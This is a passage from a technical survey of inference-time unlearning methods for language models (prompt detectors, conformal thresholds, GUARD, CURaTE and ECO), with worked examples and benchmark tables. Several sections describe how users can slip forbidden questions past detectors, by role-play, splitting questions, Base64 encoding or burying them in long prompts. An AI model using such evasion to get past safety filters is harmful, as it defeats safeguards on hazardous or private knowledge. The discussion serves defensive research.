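An instruction does much less damage to ordinary answers when the operator attaches it only to flagged prompts. Many input-level methods therefore start with a prompt detector, which flags prompts it classifies as concerning the forget set. Prompts it does not flag reach the model unchanged, so side effects can come only from unrelated prompts that the detector flags by mistake.

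Liu and colleagues describe this as splitting unlearning into two easier problems: recognizing the prompts that concern the target, and making the model respond to them as if it had never seen the data. To separate Lena Vogt from Omar Diaz, the detector has to classify every question about their clinic as falling on one side or the other, including questions nobody anticipated.

A detector's *recall* is the share of forget prompts that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged prompts that concern the forget set. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

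### A classifier with a calibrated threshold

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to estimate the probability that a prompt concerns the forget set. The 1% split of TOFU has 40 forget questions and 3,960 others, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. They therefore gave errors on the forget questions more weight in training.

Liu and colleagues flag a prompt when the probability exceeds a threshold. Because the best threshold may not be 0.5, they choose it with a calibration set of labelled prompts kept out of training. In the simpler version, they look for the threshold with the fewest misses and false alarms on that set. The other version, conformal prediction, starts from an error rate $\alpha$ that the operator will accept.

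Each calibration prompt $x_i$ with true label $y_i$ gets the score

$$s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is near 0 when the classifier is confidently right and near 1 when it is confidently wrong. The cutoff $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ scores. For a new prompt, the method computes a score for each possible label, "forget" and "retain", and keeps every label with a score of at most $\hat q$.

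In an invented example, there are 19 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 0.1$. Since $20 \times 0.9 = 18$, the cutoff is the 18th smallest score. Seventeen of the scores are below 0.4 and the other two are 0.85 and 0.97, so $\hat q = 0.85$. A new prompt has a 0.18 probability of "forget" and 0.82 of "retain", so the two labels score 0.82 and 0.18. Both scores are below the cutoff, so the method keeps both labels. Liu and colleagues flag an undecided prompt like this as a forget prompt, although the 0.5 rule would not have flagged it. If the forget probability were 0.10, the label "forget" would score 0.90 and be excluded.

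With only two labels, the procedure flags any prompt with a forget probability of at least $1-\hat q$, here 0.15. This threshold guarantees that, on average, the kept labels include the true one for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of new prompts. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits of such guarantees. They hold only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and an attacker's prompts may not. They are also averages over all prompts, so if one prompt in a hundred concerns the forget set, a detector could miss every such prompt and still be right 99% of the time. An operator who mainly wants to avoid missing forget prompts could calibrate on those alone.

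Conformal prediction can also make a detector less cautious. If the classifier is very accurate on the calibration set, $\hat q$ may be as low as 0.02, and the rule flags only prompts with a forget probability of at least 0.98. A prompt with a forget probability of 0.7 gets neither label and goes through unaltered.

Liu and colleagues compared the rules on a deliberately hard version of WMDP, in which they trained the classifier on 100 biology, 100 cybersecurity and only two chemistry questions.

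| Rule | Hazardous questions missed | False alarms on the retain set | False alarms on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.5 | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned threshold | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Conformal prediction missed fewer than half as many hazardous questions as the tuned threshold, but it flagged about one in twelve ordinary questions. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a biosecurity filter.

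The classifier made no errors in the TOFU test, including on 41,297 questions from general benchmarks, but it had trained on the same forget questions used in that test. It missed 1.5% of the forget questions when people reworded them, and 7.5% when people added text in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards). Further training on machine-written variants reduced these figures to 0.5% and 1.75%.

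Thaker and colleagues noticed that an early WMDP classifier did well by relying on a line that named each question's subject, not on the question itself. Liu and colleagues then removed the line and trained on 3,000 newly generated problems. Closely related subjects can still be confused. Their law classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions, though their economics classifier flagged none of the 114 on econometrics.

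The classifier also reads only the beginning or end of a long prompt, so a user could hide a forbidden question between stretches of harmless text. Liu and colleagues suggest checking long prompts in pieces and flagging the whole prompt if any piece looks suspicious.

### GUARD

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller classifier. It runs the prompt through a frozen language model, averages the vectors from the second-to-last layer, and classifies the prompt with a simple network trained on such averages. When GUARD flags a prompt, it restricts the answer during generation and leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is a decoding method that uses a prompt detector.

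For a flagged question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, GUARD first searches the forget set for the most similar answer. Another language model picks out the phrases to ban, here "historical fiction". The main model then answers using beam search, which develops several partial answers in parallel and keeps the ones with the lowest cost. The cost of adding a token is

$$C = -\log P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + \text{penalty}.$$

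The penalty is infinite if the text now ends in any part of a banned phrase, or if its last word has an embedding similarity of 0.5 or more to one. Less similar words get a smaller penalty. In an invented example, "Historical" has a probability of 0.9, so its negative log-probability is only 0.11, but the ban makes its total score infinite. "Romance" has a probability of 0.02, so its score is 3.9 plus a small penalty. This is lower, so "Romance" is now the better choice.

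On the 1% split of TOFU with Llama-2-7B, GUARD reached a forget quality of 0.165, higher than any other method tested, and left model utility unchanged. Without the similarity penalty, forget quality fell to 0.003. GUARD also depends on finding the right stored answer, because if it bans the wrong words, the model can still give the forbidden answer. For reworded TOFU questions, the search found the right answer 91% to 95% of the time, or 96% to 97% with a second model to re-rank the results.

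Published figures for GUARD's classifier differ widely. Deng and colleagues report that it missed at most 2.6% of reworded TOFU forget questions and raised false alarms on at most 0.33% of general questions. When Bae and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, recall was 94% but precision was only 35%, so about two in three flagged prompts were false alarms. Training data may explain much of the difference. Deng and colleagues used more than 80,000 negative examples for each TOFU split, many of them reworded or adversarial, while Bae and colleagues' retain sets had at most 3,800 examples. RETURN, one of the benchmarks Bae and colleagues used, also requires finer distinctions than TOFU, because only half of the questions about each person belong to the forget set.

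A false alarm does less harm in GUARD than in a system that refuses to answer, because GUARD bans only a few words. But the restricted search is slow. Bae and colleagues measured an extra 25.5 seconds per query.

### CURaTE

Both classifiers must be retrained whenever the forget set grows. Bae and colleagues avoid this in CURaTE by comparing each prompt with a stored list of removal requests. They train the comparison model only once, before any requests arrive, so they need neither a forget set nor a retain set.

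This model is a small sentence embedding network (109 million parameters) that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Such models normally place sentences about similar subjects close together, which is too coarse for unlearning. For example, "What is Lena Vogt's profession?" and "What is Lena Vogt's nationality?" are nearly identical, but an unlearning request may cover only the first.

To teach the model this difference, Bae and colleagues took 6,000 questions from a public dataset and had a language model write variations on each. Every original question gave three training pairs, illustrated here with invented examples:

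| Pair | First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | What is Lena Vogt's profession? | What does Lena Vogt do for a living? | 1 (same) |
| Original and lookalike | What is Lena Vogt's profession? | What is Lena Vogt's nationality? | 0 (different) |
| Paraphrase and its lookalike | What does Lena Vogt do for a living? | What does Lena Vogt do for exercise? | 0 (different) |

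They trained on these 18,000 pairs with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching sentences together and pushes the others apart:

$$L = \frac{1}{2|T|}\sum_{(q,q',y)\in T}\Big[\,y\,d(q,q')^2 + (1-y)\max\big(0,\;m-d(q,q')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $T$ is a batch of pairs, $y$ is the label, $d$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $m$ is a margin, set to 0.5. A matching pair at a distance of 0.2 contributes $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the sum, and the loss pulls the vectors together until the distance is zero. A lookalike pair at the same distance contributes $(0.5-0.2)^2 = 0.09$, and the loss pushes the vectors apart until the distance reaches 0.5 and the pair contributes nothing.

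The lookalikes were essential. Bae and colleagues also trained a version that used random questions as the non-matching sentences. The table shows averages over four benchmarks after the last round of requests.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model as downloaded) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Random non-matching questions | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Lookalike questions | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

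Training with lookalikes raised F1 by 25% compared with training with random questions, which did worse than no training at all. This is probably because two random questions usually lie beyond the margin already, so they add nothing to the loss, and the model learns mainly to pull similar sentences together. Using all three kinds of pair instead of two had a much smaller effect, raising F1 from 0.904 to 0.916 with the number of pairs held at 12,000.

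In use, the operator stores the embedding of every request $f_i$. When a prompt $p$ arrives, CURaTE computes

$$s_{\max} = \max_i \,\cos\big(U(p),\,U(f_i)\big),$$

where $U$ is the embedding model. If $s_{\max}$ is below a threshold $\delta$, the language model answers normally. Otherwise the user gets one of 229 stock replies, such as "I don't know". Bae and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.8 for two benchmarks and 0.9 for the other two. Using 0.8 throughout gave F1 scores from 0.80 on ScienceQA to 0.96 on TOFU, so an operator who can't tune the threshold for each new set of requests would lose some accuracy.

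#### Results

Bae and colleagues added requests in stages and reworded the forget questions for testing, because CURaTE would easily catch exact copies. The TOFU results below are for Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. They were measured after the third and last stage, when 20 authors were on the list. Scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so they should be low for the forget set and high elsewhere. UniErase edits the model to output a special token that triggers a refusal.

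| Method | Forget set | Retain set | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.509 | 0.973 | 0.913 |
| NPO | 0.065 | 0.815 | 0.895 |
| GUARD | 0.129 | 0.775 | 0.876 |
| UniErase | 0.062 | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| CURaTE | 0.043 | 0.961 | 0.913 |

CURaTE had the best score in every column except retain, where the original model scored slightly higher. Results on the newer Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B followed the same pattern, though every figure comes from a single run.

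On RETURN, which covers real people, each stage added 30 questions about three people. CURaTE processed a stage in 0.04 seconds, compared with 249 seconds for NPO, so it would almost immediately protect a person whose address the model was leaking. It added 0.01 seconds to each query.

To test for false alarms, Bae and colleagues wrote near-miss questions, which resemble forget questions but have different answers. CURaTE scored almost the same as the original model on the TOFU near misses (0.597 against 0.599). But the near misses for TOFU and RETURN were easy to tell from forget questions because the instructions for writing them banned proper names. For example, "How many films did Ingmar Bergman direct?" was paired with a question about how many colours a rainbow has.

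TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was a harder test. One forget question asks which EU countries have big oil reserves, and its near miss asks which are known for wine production. On the near misses, CURaTE scored 0.607 in the first stage and 0.593 in the third, compared with 0.692 and 0.701 for the original model. If a refusal scores close to zero, CURaTE wrongly refused roughly 12% of these questions in the first stage and 15% in the third. The parameter-editing methods did far worse, scoring at most 0.370 in the third stage.

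### When forget prompts are rare

CURaTE's average precision of 0.90 comes from benchmarks in which forget questions are common. In a real service they may be very rare, and precision then falls even if the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. For example, suppose a service receives 100,000 queries, of which 100 concern the forget set, and its detector has 93% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other queries. The detector would correctly flag 93 queries and wrongly flag 999, for a precision of about 0.085.

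| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forget queries | 93 | 7 |
| 99,900 other queries | 999 | 98,901 |

The detector misses 7 forget queries and wrongly alters 999 others. Only 93 of the 1,092 flagged queries, or 8.5%, concern the forget set. To bring precision back to 90%, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.01%.

The false alarm rate is hard to measure. Liu and colleagues' TOFU classifiers raised no false alarms on 41,297 general questions, which is good evidence that their rate on such questions is below about 0.007%. But benchmark questions on unrelated subjects are easy to classify. False alarms are likely to be concentrated on neighbouring subjects, so an overall rate of 1% could mean that most questions about Omar Diaz go unanswered while questions about volcanoes are unaffected.

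### Paraphrases and indirect questions

A detector that recognizes only familiar wording provides little protection. O3 (2025) trains a small add-on to make the model forget, and uses a detector to decide how strongly to apply it. On ScienceQA, O3 reduced accuracy to between 5% and 21% on the original questions the model was meant to forget, but Bae and colleagues found that the method failed when they reworded the questions.

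Other prompts lack the obvious clues. *Cascade* (2026) includes one that leaves out the name and asks which leadership writer was born in Taipei on a certain date. Another prompt is "Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa." It names the writer but doesn't ask for a particular fact, so it may not be close to any stored question, and the model's general reply may include a detail it was meant to forget.

Questions that require several steps of reasoning are even harder to catch. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes a test set whose questions rely on a forgotten fact without stating it. One asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. CURaTE's training may make such questions harder to catch, because its lookalike pairs teach the embedding model to separate questions about the same person that have different answers. An indirect question is likewise about the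 same person as the direct question but has a different answer.

Deliberate evasion lowers recall further. Bae and colleagues tried several jailbreaks on RETURN with two thresholds:

| Jailbreak | Caught at $\delta = 0.8$ | Caught at $\delta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a role | 78% | 96% |
| Splitting the question into pieces | 41% | over 65% |

Both thresholds are more cautious than the 0.9 used for RETURN in the main experiments. At 0.9, CURaTE would have caught no more than the first column shows. Base64 encoding turns the question into seemingly random characters, which removes most of the meaning that the detector relies on. Bae and colleagues suggest checking for encoded text before computing the embedding.

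Another option is to check the answer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a second language model, the verifier, to score how well each draft withholds the target. If the score is too low, the main model tries again with the verifier's comments. Conformal prediction sets the maximum number of drafts so that a chosen share $1-\alpha$ of prompts, such as 90%, should end with an acceptable answer. In tests on facts about famous people with ten pairs of models, the average score rose from 6.1 to 9.0 out of 10, with 2.7 drafts per answer. Checking the answer can catch an indirect question that a prompt detector would miss, but it adds a delay even when the first draft passes. If the verifier misjudges a share $\epsilon$ of answers, the guarantee weakens from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\epsilon$.

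### Very large numbers of requests

Parameter-editing methods tend to do more damage as requests accumulate. In *FIT to Forget* (2026), Llama-2-7B-chat scored 36.6% on MMLU after NPO was used for 300 successive requests, compared with 47.3% for a retrained model. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the scores were 5.8% and 27.3%. A stored list leaves the model's abilities intact, but it also has problems at scale.

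Searching the list takes a manageable amount of time. Bae and colleagues' search took about 5 milliseconds per query with 200,000 stored requests. With a million requests, an exact search took 623 milliseconds and an approximate search took 115. The approximate search found only about 79% of the ten closest entries, so it might sometimes miss the entry that should trigger a refusal.

False alarms are the more serious concern, because a prompt needs to resemble only one stored request to be refused. Suppose an unrelated query has a one-in-a-million chance of matching each request, independently. With 1,000 requests, 0.1% of unrelated queries would be refused. With a million, 63% would. Real requests overlap, so the rate should still rise, but more slowly. On RETURN with Qwen3-1.7B, CURaTE matched the original model on retained questions about the same people after the first stage. After the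 tenth, it scored 0.575, compared with 0.614 for the original model. The list of stored requests held only 300 questions, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how the method performs with thousands or millions.

Grouping removal requests could help identify which prompts to alter. *ICCU* (2026) describes a system that sorts its stored rules into clusters and sends a query straight to the model if the query is far from every cluster. If the query is near a cluster, a language model checks whether any of the rules applies, because closeness between embeddings is only a rough sign of relevance. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also uses clusters, but its method responds to a match by changing the network's internal activations.

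### Whether a refusal counts as unlearning

CURaTE scored 0.043 on the TOFU forget set in a comparison where lower is better, but that is far too low when judged against a retrained model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Llama-2-7B-chat retrained without the same 20 authors still had a word overlap of 0.395 with the correct answers, although those questions kept their original wording. Because the retrained model's guesses share many words with the correct answers, a system that gives stock replies fails the test of output-space unlearning, however accurate its detector is.

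Refusals can also reveal information. If the system refuses to discuss Lena Vogt but guesses freely about a doctor who doesn't exist, a user can infer that Vogt is on the list. Varying the wording of the refusal doesn't prevent this. The problem would be smaller with a model that usually admits when it doesn't know someone, because a refusal would then resemble its ordinary behaviour.

Bae and colleagues reply that matching a retrained model is the wrong goal for a service in use. Their looser goal, behavioral unlearning, accepts refusals but also requires the system to act on a removal request quickly and lose no other knowledge. Their TruthfulQA experiment supports part of this argument. A model that stops giving one false answer may give a different one, so they measured success by how closely the replies resembled refusals. "I don't know" also serves someone with a medical question better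 than a convincing guess.

This definition is too easy to satisfy, because any filter that blocks the right questions meets it, whatever the model has learned. A reliable refusal may be enough for hazardous knowledge. But a refusal can also reveal that there was something to hide, so if a person wants to conceal that too, it would be better for the model to guess.

A prompt detector can work with either a refusal or an uninformed answer. Liu and colleagues aim for an uninformed answer by adding noise to flagged prompts.

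## Corrupting the embeddings of a prompt

Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), a method Liu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, gets uninformed answers to flagged prompts from a model that still contains the information. It alters the vectors that represent a flagged prompt and has the unchanged model answer the altered version.

Suppose the detector flags the question about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which in Llama-2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. ECO changes some of these numbers before the remaining layers process them. On TOFU, it uses a second small classifier to find the tokens that belong to names. If the vectors for "Carmen Montenegro" become unrecognizable, the later layers receive a question about an author's genre with nothing to identify the author, so "Historical" should lose its advantage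 over other answers.

Let $e = (e_1, \dots, e_T)$ be the embeddings of a prompt with $T$ tokens. The damaged prompt is

$$\tilde e = \mathrm{Corrupt}(e;\sigma),$$

where the number $\sigma$ sets the strength of the damage. The output is $\tilde h(\tilde e;\theta_o)$, where $\tilde h$ is the model without its lookup step and $\theta_o$ are the original parameters. (The paper defines the corruption function in two ways. In the main definition it returns the whole damaged prompt, as here, but the formulas for tuning $\sigma$ add its output to the original embeddings, as if it returned only the change.)

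### Why not simply refuse?

Liu and colleagues reject stock refusals because these replies fail output-space unlearning and can reveal whom the detector is protecting. ECO does much better at output-space unlearning. On the 10% split of TOFU, its answers had a word overlap of 0.307 with the correct answers, compared with 0.021 for stock refusals and 0.395 for a retrained Llama-2-7B-chat.

The published examples are less convincing on the second problem. Only one of the seven TOFU examples in the paper shows a believable guess. When asked for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City, the model with a corrupted prompt answered "Rohan Miller". Among the other examples, one reply was empty, another was "[I need help]", and a question about how Montenegro's parents influenced her writing got the reply "The influence of her writing?" A retrained model would more likely invent a fluent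 biography. A user who gets normal answers about other authors and broken ones about Montenegro can infer that she is on the list, just as they could from a refusal.

A membership inference test such as LiRA-Forget would measure how well ECO hides a removal, but Liu and colleagues didn't run one. They point out that the strongest tests need many extra models and that existing attacks on language models barely beat guessing. They also say privacy is outside the scope of their work, which seems inconsistent with a privacy argument against refusals.

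### Choosing the strength

If $\sigma$ is too small, the model can still answer the question. To find a suitable value, Liu and colleagues compare the model's scores on corrupted forget prompts with an estimate of what a retrained model would score:

$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i}\Big|\,m_i\big(\tilde h(\mathrm{Corrupt}(e;\sigma);\theta_o)\big) - \hat v_i\,\Big| .$$

Here $M$ is the list of chosen scores, $m_i$ is one of them, and $\hat v_i$ is its estimated value for the retrained model. For four-option questions, the score is accuracy and the estimate is 25%.

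Accuracy changes only when a prediction switches from one option to another, so a tiny change in $\sigma$ usually has no effect on it and an ordinary gradient is useless. The method therefore tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller value and compares the results:

$$g_k = \frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu) - d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}, \qquad \sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k - \eta\, g_k .$$

The constant $\mu$ is the size of the trial change, and $\eta$ controls how far $\sigma$ moves.

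Suppose $\sigma_k = 4$, $\mu = 1$ and $\eta = 20$. With a strength of 5 the model gets 45% of the forget questions right, which is 0.20 above the target. With a strength of 3 it gets 55% right, which is 0.30 above. Then

$$g_k = \frac{0.20-0.30}{2} = -0.05, \qquad \sigma_{k+1} = 4 - 20\times(-0.05) = 5 .$$

More corruption brought the score closer to 25%, so the strength increases from 4 to 5, and the next step tries new values on either side of 5.

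The search needs only the model's outputs, so the operator doesn't have to backpropagate through the network, as training a soft prompt requires. Each step runs the model on the tuning questions twice.

However, when accuracy is the only score, this objective doesn't penalize corruption that is stronger than necessary. If a strength of 12 reduces the model to guessing, a strength of 50 probably will too. Both values then give $d = 0$, even though the written answers might be much stranger at 50.

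Liu and colleagues also tuned $\sigma$ without a separate target for each task. They had another model write 100 refusals and statements of ignorance, and adjusted $\sigma$ to make the answers resemble these. Forget quality on TOFU was 0.919, compared with 0.967 for the usual targets, and accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions was 25.8%, compared with 26.6%. So ECO doesn't seem to need a precise estimate of the retrained model's behaviour, at least on these measures.

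### What is left of the question

The two main kinds of corruption are noise and zeroing. Noise adds random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Zeroing sets the $k$ largest entries of a vector to zero, so its parameter is $k$ instead of $\sigma$. For example, suppose a token has the embedding $(0.2, 1.1, -0.1, 0.7)$. Noise on the first entry could turn it into $(1.9, 1.1, -0.1, 0.7)$, and zeroing the two largest entries would give $(0.2, 0, -0.1, 0)$. Liu and colleagues say that they corrupt only the first entry of each vector because earlier work on attacks found that changing a few entries was enough to steer a model's output. They test several other choices in further experiments.

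To test how much of a prompt survives corruption, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was asked to repeat corrupted questions word for word. One question was how Harry Potter proves he is the master of the Elder Wand. With noise of strength 1, the model repeated the question correctly. At strength 5 it produced a simpler question about how Harry defeats Voldemort, at 10 it produced nonsense containing the word "Wand", and at 15 it asked for the text it was supposed to repeat.

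The model's answers to the corrupted question changed too. At a strength of 10, the answer was still about J.K. Rowling's series, but at 15 it was about the television show *Stranger Things*. Under heavy zeroing, the model instead replied that the message was hard to decipher.

A model may be able to use a question that it cannot repeat. When Liu and colleagues zeroed 20% of the entries in the embeddings of a computer security question, the model could not repeat the question, but its answer restated it almost in full. They call such inputs "ghost tokens". Their conference slides list why the method works as a question for future work.

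Unlike a retrained model, which never learned the answer, a model using ECO has learned it but receives a corrupted question. Suppose a user asks in one prompt for Lena Vogt's profession and the translation of a sentence. A retrained model could still translate the sentence, but if ECO corrupts every token, the model may fail to answer either request.

ECO tunes only the strength of its noise, and the direction is random. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) chooses the direction too, but it is designed for classifiers rather than models that write text. Before any request arrives, it calculates how changes to the input affect the model's output for each subclass and stores the average directions. To forget a subclass, it uses these directions to build the change that it applies to new inputs. It is unrelated to the ERASE method for in-context learning.

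### Results on TOFU

The experiments in this and the following parts used models from 2024 or earlier. Liu and colleagues tested ECO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat and Phi-1.5. They tuned the noise once, for Llama-2 on the 1% split, and reused the value for the other five combinations of model and split. Forget quality was between 0.58 and 0.96 with noise and above 0.96 with zeroing, so the test behind this metric never detected a difference from the retrained model.

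Forget quality doesn't cover everything, though. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat on the 10% split:

| Model | Probability of the correct answer (per token) | Word overlap with the correct answer | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| Retrained | 0.148 | 0.395 | 1.000 |
| ECO with noise | 0.0003 | 0.078 | 0.581 |
| ECO with zeroing | 0.100 | 0.307 | 0.967 |

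With noise, the model assigned the correct answers about a five-hundredth of the probability that the retrained model did, yet it passed the forget quality test. Forget quality depends on the truth ratio, which stays about the same if noise makes both right and wrong answers a few hundred times less likely. Liu and colleagues' own condition is that every chosen score should be close to the retrained model's. The noise version fails this condition because its word overlap is only a fifth of the retrained model's. Zeroing comes much closer to the retrained model on all three measures.

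The paper's main text says that the choice of corruption function makes little difference. Its own comparison for Llama-2-7B-chat contradicts this:

| Corruption | Forget quality, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the first entries | 0.766 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Noise on random entries | 0.919 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Noise on the largest entries | 0.919 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Zeroing the first entries | 0.919 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
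| Zeroing the largest entries | 0.919 | 0.866 | 0.984 |
| Reversing the sign of the first entries | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Reversing the sign of the largest entries | 0.405 | 0.545 | 0.581 |

All three kinds of noise failed on the 10% split. Liu and colleagues say they used the same strength as in the main experiment, where noise scored 0.581, so the method may be sensitive to details that the paper doesn't describe. Reversing the sign of every entry also failed, because it made the model favour wrong answers more than a retrained model would. Forget quality was 0.0002 on the 1% split and zero on the other two.

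In the appendix, Liu and colleagues suggest that noise may need extra tuning and recommend always searching for the best function and strength. They could measure forget quality on TOFU because a retrained model existed. An operator without a retrained model couldn't do this and might not notice a failure like those in the table.

Model utility hardly changed. On the 1% split it stayed at 0.626, and on the 10% split it fell to 0.623 with noise and 0.624 with zeroing. But word overlap on world facts fell from 0.892 to 0.875 on the 10% split, about as much as if the system had got two of the 117 questions wrong. A few harmless prompts must therefore have been altered, even though the detector had raised no false alarms in its own test.

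*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* presents a more recent method that alters internal activations instead of embeddings and needs no training or gradients. Compared with 16 other methods on TOFU, it was the only one that suppressed memorized answers in every Llama configuration without making the model collapse. It also kept working under jailbreaks and after ten successive requests.

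### Hazardous knowledge in 100 models

For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 questions written by GPT-4 instead of the real test questions. They then used the same $\sigma$ for every other model. The table shows accuracy for three of them.

| Model | Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
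| | RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| | ECO | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | none | 71.6% | 53.4% | 51.9% | 67.7% |
| | RMU | 32.0% | 52.7% | 31.4% | 66.1% |
| | ECO | 25.0% | 23.4% | 26.4% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | none | 76.5% | 57.4% | 48.9% | 74.7% |
| | ECO | 23.2% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 74.7% |

ECO brought all three models' accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, including that of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion parameters. RMU came fairly close on biology and cybersecurity but barely changed accuracy on chemistry. The chemistry result doesn't measure how well RMU works, because Liu and colleagues used RMU models already trained by Li and colleagues, who had deliberately left chemistry out of the unlearning. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that RMU's effectiveness may vary between subjects.

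The full experiment covered 78 general models and 22 models specialized in biology, chemistry or programming. Average biology accuracy for the general models fell from 64.3% to 25.0%, and no model scored above 27.7% on any of the three hazardous subjects. A model's initial accuracy made no difference to the outcome. For example, the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B fell from 79.2% to 23.7%.

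One value of $\sigma$ suits 100 models with different embeddings, probably because the objective is flat. Any strength that makes the question unreadable brings accuracy down to chance, so the value found on Zephyr-7B only had to be high enough for the other models. The experiment is good evidence that noise can destroy a multiple-choice question in almost any model, but weaker evidence that the same noise would make each model write the kind of answers its retrained version would.

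Liu and colleagues also checked whether the correct option could be predicted from the model's logits. They trained a simple classifier on the logits for half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The classifier often succeeded without ECO, but with ECO it did no better than chance on any of the three models they tried, so seeing the logits gives a user no advantage over seeing only the answer.

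### A novel and news articles

Copyrighted text requires a different test because the aim is to stop the model from reproducing long passages. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and on BBC News articles from February 2024 until they could reproduce the text. They used the models from before this fine-tuning as the retrained models.

They compared the first 256 tokens of each system's output with the original passage, using four measures of text similarity. The average similarity gap is the average difference between these scores and the retrained model's, so zero is ideal. For OLMo-7B, the gap on the news text was 71.2 points before unlearning and 1.5 after ECO, the best result of any method tested. On the novel, it fell from 74.7 to 2.1, though one parameter-editing method reached 1.0. Always giving stock replies to the news prompts would have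 left a gap of 11.3.

The gap on the news was between 1.5 and 6.2 for 18 of the 19 models. For Llama-2-7B it was 11.3, so ECO did no better on that model than stock replies had done in the other comparison.

Given the novel's sentence about Mrs. Dursley's nice, normal day, the model wrote about a studious family that collected postage stamps. Given a headline about sinkholes above a railway tunnel, it advertised the BBC News app. Neither completion reveals the protected text. But the news detector was trained only on headlines, so a user who supplied an article's opening paragraph might get past it. Liu and colleagues suggest training it on individual sentences to prevent this.

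OLMo-7B with ECO averaged 53.3% accuracy on eleven general benchmarks, the same as before unlearning, which Liu and colleagues count as no loss. The model that had never trained on the news articles scored 59.2%, so fine-tuning on them had lowered accuracy by nearly six points, and ECO did not reverse the drop. ECO leaves prompts unrelated to the forget set unchanged, so an operator who wants to undo all the effects of training on that set needs a method that also acts on those prompts.

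### Separating neighbouring subjects

The best test of whether ECO avoids knowledge entanglement uses pairs of related subjects from MMLU. Li and colleagues had proposed it to check how precisely a method can remove knowledge. The model has to forget economics, law and physics but keep econometrics, jurisprudence and mathematics. Liu and colleagues ran it on Zephyr-7B:

| Subject | Goal | Original | RMU | ECO |
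|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | forget | 58.1% | 27.3% | 20.6% |
| Law | forget | 45.0% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Physics | forget | 41.8% | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| Econometrics | keep | 47.4% | 41.2% | 47.4% |
| Jurisprudence | keep | 74.1% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| Mathematics | keep | 34.6% | 29.2% | 34.6% |

RMU removed the three target subjects but badly damaged jurisprudence. The original model was 49 points above chance on that subject, and RMU removed 37 of those points, or about three quarters. This damage would be expected if the network represents law and jurisprudence in similar ways, because RMU pushes the activations for legal text towards a meaningless point. RMU also removed more than half of the model's small advantage over guessing in mathematics and about a quarter of its advantage in econometrics. ECO left the scores on all three retained subjects unchanged.

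Those scores would be identical whenever the detector flags none of the retained questions, however entangled the network's knowledge is. The test therefore measured whether a classifier can tell MMLU's law questions from its jurisprudence questions. Doing this is a real achievement, and RMU had no equivalent way to keep the subjects apart. But MMLU labels every question, while someone has to decide which questions about Lena Vogt's clinic a request to forget her covers.

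The jurisprudence score is also hard to reconcile with the law detector's 8 false alarms on the 108 jurisprudence questions. If ECO had reduced the model to guessing on those eight, accuracy should have fallen to about 70%. The two results may come from different versions of the detector, since the early ones could use the line that names each question's subject.

*Position* (2024) argues that many unlearning benchmarks share properties that can make progress look greater than it is. A subject label in the prompt, for example, can have this effect.

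When Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 78 models, average accuracy on general benchmarks usually fell slightly. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, it fell from 66.2% to 64.8%. These results fit the abstract's claim of "nearly zero side effects" better than the main text's claim that ECO retains knowledge perfectly.

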